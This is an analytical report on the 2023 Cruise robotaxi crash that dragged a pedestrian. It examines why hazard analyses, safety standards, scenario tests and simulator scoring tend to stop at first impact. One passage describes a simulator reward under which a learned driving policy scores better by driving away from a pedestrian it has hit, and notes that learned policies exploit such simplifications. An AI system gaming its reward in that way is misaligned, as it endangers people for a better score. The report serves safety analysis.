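Cruise may never have considered that its car could drive off with someone underneath. That would explain why neither report describes a check under the car, why the safety team was asking for better detection the next day, and why Cruise had to work out the risk after the crash. The main evidence against this explanation is the emergency stop after a frontal impact, which looks like a precaution for people in front of the car. But the designers might have chosen that stop for another reason, such as possible damage to the car.

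There is much less evidence that Cruise had considered the danger and dismissed it as too rare. Vogt's "edge case" remark and the estimate both came after the crash. If engineers had made an earlier estimate, they would presumably have started from it, but Cruise's chronology in the recall report does not mention one. They could still have informally judged the danger too rare to address.

The remaining possibility is that Cruise had a safeguard and it failed. The emergency stop would have kept the car still if the software had not misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact. This is close to Cruise's account, in which the car should have stayed stationary but the subsystem triggered the wrong response. But Cruise wrote that account a month after the crash, when it had an interest in presenting a gap in its design as a single classification error. A safeguard against such a serious injury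 should have had a backup in case the software misclassified the impact, and neither report describes one.

Cruise's designers probably understood that a car should stay put after some frontal impacts with people, and built a safeguard for that, but did not work through what would happen if the software misjudged where the car had hit someone. An entry in Cruise's hazard analysis from before October 2023 could confirm or refute this, especially if it covered a trapped pedestrian and listed a misjudged impact as a possible cause. So could a record of a test in which engineers put a dummy under the car and checked whether it tried to pull over.

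## Why do automotive hazard analyses tend to stop at the crash?

With standard automotive methods, engineers need only a few lines to analyze a car that drives off with someone underneath, but one of them has to think of the situation first. The field's definitions, rating scales and usual examples mostly concern the seconds before an impact, so they offer little help with what a car should do afterward when no human is driving.

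### How a HARA works

ISO 26262 requires a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) early in development, so that the team knows which malfunctions need the strictest engineering. Carmakers normally keep the results confidential. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) gives a full HARA for a driverless vehicle that follows road crews along the hard shoulder of German motorways. For a car that can pull away from rest, the six steps of its process would run as follows.

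1. List what the system does, working from the "item definition". ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the part of ISO 26262 on the concept phase, puts this definition immediately before the HARA. One function is "accelerate from rest".
2. List how each function could malfunction, for example by accelerating when it should not.
3. Name the resulting hazard, which here is that the car moves unexpectedly.
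4. Combine the hazard with situations the car may be in, such as waiting at a crosswalk or standing over a person. ISO 26262 calls each combination a hazardous event.
5. Rate each event for severity, exposure and controllability. Together the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL.
6. Write a safety goal for each event that receives an ASIL, such as "prevent unintended acceleration".

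Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal). Exposure is how often the car is in the situation, from E1 (less than once a year for most drivers) to E4 (almost every drive). Controllability runs from C0 to C3, and at C3 fewer than 90% of the people involved could avoid the harm. The strictest level is ASIL D and the mildest is ASIL A. Below ASIL A is QM ("quality management"), where a company's ordinary quality processes are enough.

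### Rating a car that pulls away with a person underneath

Being dragged under a car can kill, so the severity is S3, the highest rating. A pinned person cannot get clear, there is no driver to brake, and remote staff may connect too late, so the controllability is C3, the worst rating. LDRA's *ISO 26262* reproduces a table that gives this combination ASIL A at E1, B at E2, C at E3 and D at E4, so the result depends entirely on exposure.

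Suppose a robotaxi covers 50,000 miles a year. Cruise estimated that a serious collision of this kind could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles, so any one car would have one every 200 to 2,000 years. People may end up under a stopped car more often than that, because the estimate covers only collisions that the faulty software would have made dangerous. But even if people ended up under a stopped car ten times as often as the estimate, the exposure would still be E1, which gives ASIL A.

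Some teams would choose an even lower class, E0, which ISO 26262 provides for situations that a team considers incredible. An event in that class needs no ASIL or safety goal, so it drops out of the analysis. Cruise's chief executive called the October 2 crash an "edge case" the next day, and a designer who took the same view two years earlier could have used E0 to exclude such a crash.

The difference between E1 and E0 matters more than any other on the scale because a hazard rated E1 can still receive ASIL A. Although ASIL A is the mildest level, it produces a written safety goal that somebody has to meet and somebody else can check. Koopman draws a related lesson from the Cruise crash, that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

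The exposure rating changes if the team asks how often a person is under the car when it is about to pull over after hitting a pedestrian. At least one of the five pedestrian collisions in NHTSA's Cruise investigation left a person under the car. ISO 26262 also allows teams to judge exposure by share of operating time, with E2 below 1%, E3 from 1% to 10%, and E4 above 10%. The table applies those bands to the share of pedestrian collisions instead.

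| How the team judges exposure | Class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is incredible | E0 | No ASIL, no safety goal |
| Over all driving | E1 | ASIL A |
| After hitting a pedestrian, if 0.5% end up underneath | E2 | ASIL B |
| After hitting a pedestrian, if 5% end up underneath | E3 | ASIL C |
| After hitting a pedestrian, if 20% end up underneath | E4 | ASIL D |

This uses the scale beyond its purpose, which is to describe how often a situation arises in ordinary use. Teams could also abuse this approach, since any event looks common if they assume enough of what leads up to it. A sensible limit is to assume only what must be true before the function runs. Cruise's post-collision pullover ran only after the software had detected a collision, so a team analyzing it could assume a collision but not that the victim was under the car.

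ISO 26262 offers some support for this approach. It warns teams against describing situations in so much detail that the ASIL falls, and "stopped on top of a pedestrian after a misclassified impact" is very detailed. The broader "stopped after hitting a pedestrian" leads the team to consider everywhere the pedestrian might be.

Controllability ratings can also mislead a team. The automotive consultancy Kugler Maag explains that controllability measures whether people in danger can avoid injury by reacting in time. The person who reacts is usually the driver, though sometimes a pedestrian can jump clear. Stolte and colleagues rated their vehicle's detection of obstacles, including people, as only QM, because the vehicle travels at no more than 12 km/h and the people involved can generally control the situation. Cruise's pullover peaked at almost the same speed, 12.4 km/h (7.7 mph). The QM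 rating is reasonable for people standing on a hard shoulder, but a low speed doesn't help someone trapped under a car, who can't move out of the way.

A team could also lower the rating by counting on remote staff to stop the car. At E1, changing C3 to C2 lowers it from ASIL A to QM. On October 2, the team would have been relying on remote staff who connected after the car had started moving.

A high ASIL doesn't have to apply to the whole driving system. Stolte and colleagues initially gave their highest rating, ASIL D, to keeping the vehicle on the hard shoulder, which placed heavy demands on its perception, control software and actuators. They then limited how sharply the vehicle could steer, assigned ASIL D to that limit, and lowered the rating for staying on the shoulder to ASIL B. A robotaxi's designers might similarly add a separate device that blocks propulsion after a suspected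 contact. The device would carry the strictest requirement, and less would depend on learned perception software, which is much harder to verify.

### What if nothing has malfunctioned?

A HARA starts from malfunctions, but Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the Cruise crash. Koopman and Widen point out that ISO 26262 implicitly treats a system as safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent. The Cruise car's software classified the collision as a side impact, and the car then pulled over, as its designers had specified. A safety goal against unintended acceleration would have helped little, because the car accelerated as designed.

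The boundary is somewhat blurry. Cruise's designers presumably intended the collision detection subsystem to recognize frontal impacts, so in a broad sense the misclassification departed from their intent. A HARA also doesn't require the team to know the cause of a malfunction. The team could have written "the car pulls over when it should stay stopped" and rated that event without deciding whether a broken sensor or a blocked view would cause it. But much of the later work under ISO 26262 goes into detecting faulty parts and tolerating their failure, which would not have helped with a lidar that was working normally but could not detect the pedestrian.

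ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), directly covers this kind of case. Its central concept is the functional insufficiency, which is either a gap in the specification or a limit on what the technology can do. A triggering condition is a circumstance in which the insufficiency leads to hazardous behavior. The October 2 crash fits these terms well.

| SOTIF term | The Cruise crash |
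|---|---|
| Performance insufficiency | The bodywork hid most of the pedestrian from the lidar, and tracking placed her beside the car |
| Insufficiency of specification | The rules allowed a pullover after a supposed side impact with a person, without a check on where that person was |
| Triggering condition | A pedestrian low on the ground, directly in front of the car |
| Hazardous behavior | The car moved with her underneath |

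The gap in the specification was the more serious of the two insufficiencies. Better sensors would make misclassifications less likely but not eliminate them. A rule that kept the car still until somebody had located the pedestrian would have made this misclassification harmless.

ISO 21448 also divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting where the car operates. They look for unknown ones through analysis and testing, and then treat those they find as known.

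"Unknown" here means unknown to the development team. Paramedics and firefighters have long known that pedestrians can end up under cars, so a team could have made this a known scenario by asking them instead of waiting for a test car to encounter it.

### The same case in STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the commands a system gives and identifies when each one would be dangerous. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) presents it as based on an accident model called STAMP, and contrasts STAMP with the older model of an accident as a chain of events. The older model emphasizes redundancy, or adding backups so that one failure does not lead to the next. A second lidar beside the first would have added redundancy, but the bodywork would have blocked its view too.

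The analysis has four steps. The team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is injury to someone outside the car, and the hazard is that the car moves while touching a person. The team then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each part of the system and what information comes back. At Cruise, remote staff could instruct the ADS, and the ADS commanded the motor, brakes and steering. The ADS received sensor data, and the remote staff received video.

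The team then considers four ways in which each command could be unsafe. The table does this for propulsion after a collision.

| How the command becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The ADS gives it in the wrong circumstances | Propulsion commanded while a person is in contact with the vehicle |
| The ADS fails to give it when the car needs it | The car stays on a railroad crossing as a train approaches |
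| The ADS gives it too early or too late | The car moves before remote staff have looked for the injured person |
| The ADS keeps giving it for too long | The car drives on after its wheels meet unexplained resistance |

The Cruise car did all of these on October 2 except stay on a railroad crossing. It moved with a person underneath before anyone at Cruise had seen the scene, and it kept going for about five seconds after its traction control activated.

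The last step is to work out why the system would give an unsafe command. STPA treats every controller as having a process model, an internal picture of the thing it controls, and many accidents happen because that picture is wrong. The Cruise car's process model incorrectly indicated that the car had been in a side collision and had not yet reached a valid stopping place. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that when the car began to pull over, its software was in effect no longer keeping track of the fact that it had just run over a presumed pedestrian.

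The car's camera and wheels also provided information that could have corrected its assessment of the crash, but the software didn't use it for that purpose. An STPA team would look for this kind of gap, where a system receives information but doesn't use it to update its model of the situation.

Reversing the unsafe command gives a safety constraint that, after possible contact with a person, the car must not move under its own power until it has positive confirmation that nobody is touching it or underneath it. The team then asks how the car could still violate the constraint. It might fail to detect the contact, or a remote worker with a poor camera view might release it. The answers become further requirements for sensors, software and staff.

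STPA does not rate exposure, so a team can't dismiss the hazard as incredible. It produces a long list of unsafe commands but doesn't rank them, so engineers still have to decide which to deal with first. The method also doesn't guarantee that anyone will think of the right context. An analyst who considers only whether the lane ahead is clear or blocked will never write "while a person is in contact with the vehicle". The table is also much easier to fill in after the crash than before it.

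Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) works backward from an accident. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) calls it STPA's "sister-process" and lists earlier uses on the Boeing 737 Max and the Fukushima nuclear disaster. CAST uses the same type of control structure as STPA, so a company that has already carried out an STPA can start investigating quickly after an accident. *Applications of CAST to Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, examines CAST as a way to learn from AI incidents.

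Nobody appears to have published an STPA or CAST study of the Cruise crash. A CAST study would examine the managers who approved the pullover, the contractors who watched the video and the regulators who issued the permits, as well as the car, and explain why each decision made sense at the time. The two commissioned reports cover only parts of this because both left out Cruise's safety processes.

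### Why the analysis ends at the impact

One reason is that engineers usually treat the crash as the harm they are trying to prevent, so they see little need to analyze what happens next. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives a typical example in which a pedestrian steps out between parked cars. The hazard is injury to vulnerable road users, and the hazardous event is the vehicle's collision with the pedestrian. This is reasonable for analyzing collision avoidance, but it leaves out everything the car does after the collision.

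Some definitions of a hazard also stop at the crash. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Lindland, 2023), a practitioner's guide published two weeks after the San Francisco crash, defines a hazard as a "precrash scenario involving human exposure to harm". The guide covers one road user pushing another into the automated vehicle, which is roughly how the pedestrian ended up in front of the Cruise car. Under its definition, though, the pullover would not be a hazard, because the crash had already happened.

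Lindland also ties harm to the car's kinetic energy at the moment of contact. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so at its top pullover speed of 7.7 mph the Cruise car had about a sixth of the energy it had when it first hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph. This measure understates the danger of the pullover because it doesn't account for the weight of the car or how far it travels, which also affect injuries from dragging.

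*Safety First for Automated Driving*, a 2019 industry white paper, goes further and defines an accident partly as an "unrecoverable loss of service", as quoted by Koopman and Widen. A vehicle that has permanently lost service makes no further decisions. But the Cruise car could still drive after hitting the pedestrian, which is why it could drag her.

Another reason is that in an ordinary car, the human driver decides what to do after a crash, so the item definition doesn't list that decision as a function. If a team adapts an older analysis for a driverless car and doesn't add the function, it will stay missing through the rest of the HARA. Cruise had automated the decision, so its engineers would have had to list it themselves.

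Without a driver, the controllability rating also loses much of its meaning. Koopman and Widen call it "potentially problematic" for uncrewed vehicles. Stolte and colleagues expect controllability to be very low in general for Level 4 and 5 vehicles with passengers. When the vehicle is empty, they find that controllability depends on the other people on the road. After a collision, the person whose reaction matters most may be unconscious and unable to react.

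Newer methods do not always fill this gap. *Integration of Safety Standards for a Unified Safety Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2025) combines HARA with STPA, which should find more hazards than either alone. But the framework is for Level 2 and Level 3 vehicles, in which a human must supervise or be ready to take over.

The third reason is that engineers usually start from the loss of a component when they define degraded modes, the states in which a car can drive only in a limited way. The first of the white paper's 12 principles, as summarized by the World Economic Forum (2019), is that a vehicle must cope with losing any critical component. Cruise defined its five degraded states in much the same way.

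Such schemes include a crash only as a possible source of damage to components. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) compiled almost 30 reasons why an automated vehicle might need to make an emergency stop. They list an accident involving the vehicle itself under loss of unrestricted driving ability, alongside hardware faults and power failures. But when the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, the change was in the situation around the car, which no component check would have revealed.

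### What the standards cover after a stop

Kröger and Brettin reviewed the rules for what happens after an automated vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition (MRC). They found that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 cover fallback only until the vehicle stops. Neither these standards nor the European and US rules they examined specify in detail how the vehicle should leave that state. Other standards add to this, but the available descriptions of them contain no clear rule for a car that may have a person underneath.

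| Standard | Main subject | What it covers once the trip goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Malfunctions | Fallback until standstill |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Functional insufficiencies | Fallback until standstill |
| UL 4600 (2023) | The whole safety case | Any loss the developer's safety case needs to address |
| ISO 23793-1 (2024) | Minimal risk maneuvers | The maneuver from start to finish, and a condition for resuming operation |
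| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Safety of Level 3 and 4 systems | Fallback, plus a clause on managing crashes and incidents |

ISO 23793-1 comes closest to a rule against moving again. According to Kröger and Brettin, it states that resuming operation after a minimal risk condition (MRC) always requires human interaction with the system. ISO (2024) describes the standard as covering the minimal risk maneuver from initiation to termination, with tests for the two simplest types, a straight stop and a stop in the lane.

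Even if this standard had existed in 2023, it might not have kept the Cruise car stopped. The car's first stop lasted about 0.05 seconds, and the car was supposed to reach its final state by pulling over. A developer could therefore argue that the car had not yet reached an MRC, and that the requirement for human involvement, which begins only at an MRC, did not apply during the pullover.

UL 4600 is broader. Koopman and Widen explain that it counts property damage and harm to animals as losses, as well as injuries to people. Its requirements come with lists of prompts, or topics for the developer to consider, which Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* describes as graded from mandatory to recommended. According to the scope of the standard, published by ANSI, these lists are not exhaustive and design teams are expected to add relevant items. A developer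 therefore can't defend an omission simply by saying that no prompt mentioned it. But a team may not think to add post-collision movement.

*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* presents UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 as filling a gap that the older standards leave for Levels 3 to 5. One useful change in ISO/TS 5083 (ISO, *Road vehicles*, 2025) is that an MRC is meant to reduce the risk of an "incident" rather than a crash. An incident is any event that causes or could cause harm, so dragging someone who has already been hit would count.

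But the fallback still has the same two triggers as in J3016, and a vehicle can hit a pedestrian without setting off either. ISO/TS 5083 has a clause titled "Management of crashes and incidents", but it is in the chapter on operating the vehicle, next to inspection, maintenance and repair. That placement suggests the clause focuses on what the company does after a crash, though its title and position are weak evidence of its contents. The document also exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it was published in April 2025, which probably include many of the robotaxis now on the road.

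Researchers who study the period after a stop can overlook the injured person too. Kröger and Brettin describe a remote operator deciding whether to move a car that has stopped in a highway lane. They list the dangers of a lost connection, a swerve into the next lane and confusion among other drivers, but don't mention someone beside or under the car. They also drew decision trees for five of their almost 30 reasons for stopping, and describe the cases as triggered by technical failures.

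Their work is still useful here because it treats moving again after stopping as a risky action that needs its own analysis. They also recognize that an operator may have no acceptable choice because staying and moving are both too dangerous. In that case, they suggest that the company ask whether the car should have been driving there at all.

### Does safety need a new definition?

Koopman and Widen argue that the standards need new definitions. They propose that a system be considered acceptable only if a safety case shows that it meets all its safety constraints. A safety constraint is "a limitation imposed on risk or other aspects of the system" by the requirements of its stakeholders, who include people the vehicle might harm.

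They also broaden related terms. Loss would include harm to society, such as blocking a fire engine, and risk would cover patterns of harm as well as single events. Their definition of a safety case omits the usual reference to "a given environment" because a driverless car has to respond acceptably even in conditions its designers did not plan for.

Koopman and Widen's change to the definition of risk matters most for the person under the car. They note that a consequence may be severe enough to be an overriding concern regardless of its probability. A team using their definition could adopt "never move with a person underneath" as a constraint without first establishing how often the situation occurs, which would remove the temptation to rate it E0.

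One could object that the existing standards already allow this analysis and companies have applied them poorly. No critic appears to have published this objection in direct response to Koopman and Widen, but they anticipate a version of it, in which engineers keep the old terms and interpret them more broadly. They answer that companies mainly interested in compliance have a strong incentive to choose the cheapest interpretation, and that a standard's meaning should be clear from its text, without separate guidance.

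For the Cruise crash, the reply is largely right. Dragging a pedestrian is vehicle behavior that causes physical injury, so it falls within ISO 21448's existing definition of a hazard. US guidance had listed post-crash behavior as a safety topic since 2017. A HARA could have rated the event at least ASIL A, and STPA could have produced the constraint that would have prevented the dragging. Koopman and Widen themselves write that techniques for identifying and analyzing hazards still apply. Their new definitions are needed more for problems such as stranded robotaxis that delay ambulances, which fit poorly into a standard concerned with malfunctions that injure people.

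But their point about incentives also applies to the dragging. A company under pressure to launch can end its scenarios at the impact, dismiss what follows as not credible and still appear to have followed the procedure. Broader definitions would make that harder to defend, but a company could interpret those narrowly too, for instance by deciding that its stakeholders had never asked for a constraint on how the vehicle moves after a collision.

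A more specific requirement would be harder to avoid. A standard could require developers to analyze every movement the car might make between first contact and the moment people take charge of the scene, and forbid them from skipping this analysis because the collision is rare. This would fit current definitions of safety. ISO could add it soon, since its catalog marks ISO/TS 5083 and Part 9 of ISO 26262, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), for revision.

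## Can scenario testing cover what happens after a crash?

A danger that a team misses in its hazard analysis can still turn up in testing. Robotaxi companies run their software through thousands of simulated situations before they release it. One of those simulations could have exposed the flaw in Cruise's pullover only if it had placed a person against the car, let the software misjudge the impact, and kept running for another two seconds. Published scenario sets rarely do this, because most end or stop scoring at the first contact.

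### Where the scenarios come from

Developers draw on past crashes, recordings of ordinary driving and lists that experts write, and then generate variations by computer.

Crash records usually come with a typology, a set of categories for how the vehicles collided. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) presents one from NHTSA, whose analysts reviewed 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which an automated driving system had been driving within the previous 30 seconds. They sorted the 1,437 that involved light vehicles into 11 types, such as rear-end and head-on. In one crash, debris lodged in an automated car's wheel well and caught fire as the car drove on. Espeland presents it as a forward impact, which accurately describes the first contact but omits the more dangerous fire that followed.

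Driving recordings have a different gap, because they may contain few crashes. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a public dataset and test for driving software, with 1,282 hours of driving from four cities. The team searched the recordings for simple attributes, such as a car's speed or whether it was in two lanes at once, and combined these into 73 scenario types. The drivers were told to drive safely, and the team left out night driving and heavy rain. A crash like the one in San Francisco, which happened at 9:29 p.m., is therefore very unlikely to appear in the dataset. None of the 14 scenario types used to grade entries in a public competition begins with a collision.

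*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a more structured approach. Waymo's engineers combine types of road user, starting and ending positions, traffic controls, road features and maneuvers. They discard combinations that can't occur where the cars operate or can't lead to a conflict. Then they check the remaining list against crash databases and recordings of human near-crashes, and add new conflicts that Waymo's cars encounter on the road.

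Generated variations change details such as speed and timing. Ten parameters with five values each give almost 10 million combinations, so Waymo selects representative cases instead of running them all.

### What the tests score

Waymo's reconstruction of fatal crashes is an early example. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) identified 107 fatal collisions in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They excluded cases with missing records, unsuitable vehicles or unmapped roads, which left 72 crashes. They then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software from February 2021, which gave them 91 cases to simulate.

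In 52 cases, the software replaced the driver whose unexpected action had led to the crash, and it avoided every collision. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided 32 of those collisions, made four less severe and left three unchanged. In all three, another vehicle hit the car it was driving from behind.

Scanlon and colleagues simulated each case five times and used the worst result, which was a cautious choice. But they judged severity by the first collision only, using impact speed for pedestrians. That measure would have counted the Cruise crash as an 18.6 mph impact and ignored the dragging. The simulated car also avoided the pedestrian in all 16 pedestrian cases, so the simulations never tested what it would do after hitting one.

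Waymo's 2022 method scores contact and the estimated risk of serious injury, and compares both with the results of a model of an attentive, sober human driver. It doesn't count contact that occurs while the Waymo car is stationary. It also leaves out later conflicts, such as another driver hitting the car after it stops, because including them would require "a probabilistic estimation of other actor behavior".

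These limits are reasonable for a test of collision avoidance, and Waymo may test post-collision behavior elsewhere. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes collision avoidance testing as one of Waymo's scenario-based programs. The 2022 paper also relies on hazard analysis and simulated deployments to find dangers that its scenario list misses.

However, Waymo's choice of cases makes post-collision behavior harder to test with the same scenarios. Collisions that the model driver cannot avoid are of little use for comparing it with the software, so Waymo does not collect extra examples of them. But a good ADS is most likely to hit somebody in these cases, and it then has to decide what to do next. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian in San Francisco too.

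Newer studies mostly use the same measures. *nuPlan-R* (2025) adds a success rate to nuPlan, which counts a run as successful if its score is above zero, so a run with a severe collision fails whatever the car does next. *PC-Diffuser* (2026), a study of a safety filter for learned driving software, reports the collision rate and nuPlan's overall score. Neither measure would distinguish a car that hit a pedestrian and stayed still from one that dragged her.

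### Which parts of Cruise's software were learned?

A shortage of post-crash examples is a particular problem for components that learn from data. The published record clearly identifies only one such component in Cruise's car, a deep learning model that predicted where other road users would go, according to the Exponent report in Cruise's filing.

| Part of the system | What the record shows about learning | Its role in the crash |
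|---|---|---|
| Perception and tracking | Redactions hide most of the description | Tracked the pedestrian only intermittently after the Nissan hit her |
| Prediction | A deep learning model | Predicted paths consistent with the Nissan hitting her |
| Planning | Redactions hide most of the description | Did not consider a collision between the two |
| Collision detection subsystem | A threshold and severity levels, with no mention of a learned model | Misjudged the impact as a side impact and selected the pullover |

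The one component known to be learned therefore did fairly well on October 2.

According to Exponent, the collision detection subsystem combined several streams of data and registered a possible collision when they exceeded a "dynamic threshold". A learned model could set such a threshold or work out which side of the car was hit, but neither Exponent nor Cruise's recall report mentions such a model.

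Exponent ruled out the loss of the pedestrian's classification as a cause of the pullover, though learned perception may have made the crash worse. A person tumbling over a car's roof looks very different from most pedestrians, and a classifier with few such examples in its training data could easily fail to recognize her. The car's bodywork also hid most of her from the lidar. More training data might have improved the tracking, but it would not have changed the rule that a car should pull over after a side impact with a person.

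### Why learned drivers get so little practice

Some newer systems use machine learning for planning as well. These systems would have to learn what to do after a collision from recorded examples or from practice in a simulator.

Real examples are scarce. In NHTSA's review, analysts coded 144 light-vehicle crashes as a single car driving forward into something, and only 21 involved a pedestrian or an animal. Other categories may contain a few more pedestrian or animal crashes, but presumably very few of them left a person under the car.

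In a system that imitates human drivers, small errors can also build up until the car is in a situation outside its training data, as Karnchanachari and colleagues explain. A collision puts the car there at once, because recordings of careful driving contain no examples of what a driver does after running someone over.

Simulators could supply the missing practice if they stayed realistic after a collision. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) describes a research simulator from Waymo that starts from real traffic recordings. *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) describes another that can run more than a million simulation steps per second. CARLA, an open simulator with realistic graphics, has a public leaderboard whose scoring rules appear in *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* and *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*.

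| Tool | Treatment of a collision |
|---|---|
| nuPlan | An at-fault collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian reduces the scenario score to zero; one with a single object, such as a cone, halves it |
| Waymax | The simulator records a collision when two objects' outlines overlap from above; the run has a fixed number of steps |
| CARLA 1.0 | Each collision with a pedestrian multiplies the penalty score by 0.50 |
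| CARLA 2.1 | The penalty score is 1 / (1 + the sum of each infraction's coefficient times its count) |
| GPUDrive | Depending on the setting, a vehicle that collides carries on, stops or disappears |

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes three settings in the GPUDrive simulator, in which a crashed vehicle stops, disappears or carries on. If the vehicle stops or disappears automatically, a learner gets no practice in deciding whether to move. If the vehicle carries on, the learner can practice moving, but the setting doesn't teach it when moving is dangerous.

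In nuPlan, a car that hits a pedestrian scores zero whether it then stays still or drives on. The simulator replays pedestrians' recorded movements, so someone the car has hit would keep walking. nuPlan also normally gives the planner very accurate object tracks, whereas the Cruise car had to act after its tracking had failed.

CARLA's formulas allow for several collisions in one run, so a collision does not automatically end the scoring. Under the 1.0 rules, two collisions with pedestrians reduce the penalty score to 0.25. But neither formula measures how far the car travels while in contact with someone. Dragging a person 20 feet would lower the score no more than bumping into them, unless the simulator registered the dragging as another collision.

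Waymax's sample learner can get a better score by driving away after hitting a pedestrian, because it loses a point at every time step in which its car overlaps another object. Suppose the car is on top of a pedestrian with 30 steps left. It loses 30 points if it stays there and she does not move, but only 10 if it drives clear in 10 steps. Fu and colleagues chose this reward to keep a research baseline simple, and they do not present it as the way Waymo trains its robotaxis. It still shows how a penalty meant to discourage collisions can encourage the wrong behavior after one.

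Learned driving policies exploit such simplifications. Fu and colleagues trained one against simulated traffic that braked to avoid it. The policy collided in 6.5% of runs against that traffic, but in about 25% when the other vehicles followed their recorded paths and did not yield.

A learned planner can also lose points for waiting. *CaRL* (2025), another study of learned planning, notes that a stationary car can be hit when the surrounding traffic doesn't react to it. nuPlan does not penalize a stopped car for being hit, but it gives a score of zero to any car that makes too little progress toward its destination.

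A Waymax recording also lasts only nine seconds, and the first second just sets up the scene. The Cruise car made its final stop 8.8 seconds after first contact. Even if a simulated collision happened immediately, the run would end before a car behaving the same way had stopped, and long before responders arrived.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* gives an idea of how much performance can drop in rare situations. Its simulated drivers learned by practicing with copies of themselves in GPUDrive. After training on 10,000 scenarios, they reached 99.81% of their goals in new scenarios and had a collision rate of 0.44%. The researchers then moved the goals behind the cars in 13 scenarios that the drivers had handled perfectly, and success fell from 100% to 53.5%. U-turns and reversing are rare, at just under 2% of the recorded driving, but they are far more common than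 a person lying under a car.

Fifteen minutes of extra training on those 13 scenarios restored the success rate to 100%. Developers could presumably add staged post-collision cases in the same way. But the drivers appear to have been tested on the same scenarios they had just practiced, so the result is weak evidence that they would cope with different ones. The study also left out pedestrians and cyclists.

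World models, which are learned simulators that predict what a car's sensors would record next, can also generate rare events, including scenes that no car has encountered. But if a model's training recordings include almost no cases of a person under a car, its predictions of how the lidar readings or wheel speeds would change have little basis. Developers would have to compare its output with physical tests before relying on it to simulate this situation.

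### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose a fleet drives N miles without a particular event. If the event happens independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λN). The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies

e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 / N ≈ 3 / N

If a fleet drives some number of miles without an event, the "rule of three" puts the 95% upper bound on the event's rate at three divided by that number. After 5 million miles without an event, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1.7 million miles. To show that an event happens less than once in 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without one. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that statistically significant claims about preventing fatal crashes would require over 10 billion miles.

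The same rule works per collision. To show that a car moves with someone underneath after fewer than 1 in 1,000 collisions with pedestrians, a company would need about 3,000 such collisions without a failure. No company should collect that evidence on public roads. Cruise's cars had five collisions with pedestrians in NHTSA's investigation. Even if the cars had behaved perfectly in all five, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 45%. (The approximation 3/N is too rough for such a small number, so this figure comes from solving (1 − p)^5 = 0.05.)

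The rule of three applies to an event that someone has already named. Good–Turing estimation, which takes its name from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, deals with types of event that nobody has seen yet:

Chance that the next observation is a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / total observations

Suppose a company has recorded 1,000 collisions, and 40 types of collision appear only once. The chance that the next collision is a new type is about 40 / 1,000, or 4%, because 40 of the recorded collisions would each be a new type when compared with the other 999.

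The estimate is uncertain. If another 20 types appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 2% to 6%. The estimate also measures only how often new types should appear, not how serious they would be, so a new type might be a scraped mirror or a trapped pedestrian.

The Good–Turing estimate depends on how finely the company divides its collisions into types. The smallest of NHTSA's 11 light-vehicle crash types contains about 1% of the crashes, or roughly 14, so no type appears only once and the estimate is zero. But those types don't record whether the car moved again or where an injured person was. If analysts added those details, some types would probably contain only one crash and the estimate would rise.

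Both formulas assume that the observations are independent and that future driving will resemble past driving. Software updates break the second assumption. For example, a fleet might drive 30 million miles without an event, 5 million on each of six software versions. If all six behave alike, the upper bound on the event rate is one in 10 million miles. If the latest version behaves differently, only its own miles clearly count, and the bound rises to one in 1.7 million miles.

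The mix of crashes varies by city. Scanlon and colleagues found that the Phoenix area had a higher proportion of fatal crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and animals than the rest of the United States. Chandler had more crashes between crossing vehicles than the rest of the Phoenix area. A rate per collision with a pedestrian should carry over to a new city better than a rate per mile, since it does not depend on how often such collisions occur. It could still change if people fall differently, for example because they are more often on scooters.

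Running 3,000 cases in simulation is easy, but the rule of three applies only if they are a random sample of the situations the car will meet. Waymo does not weight its scenarios by how often each would occur, and its 2022 paper does not use them to estimate an overall crash rate.

### Can a scenario set be complete?

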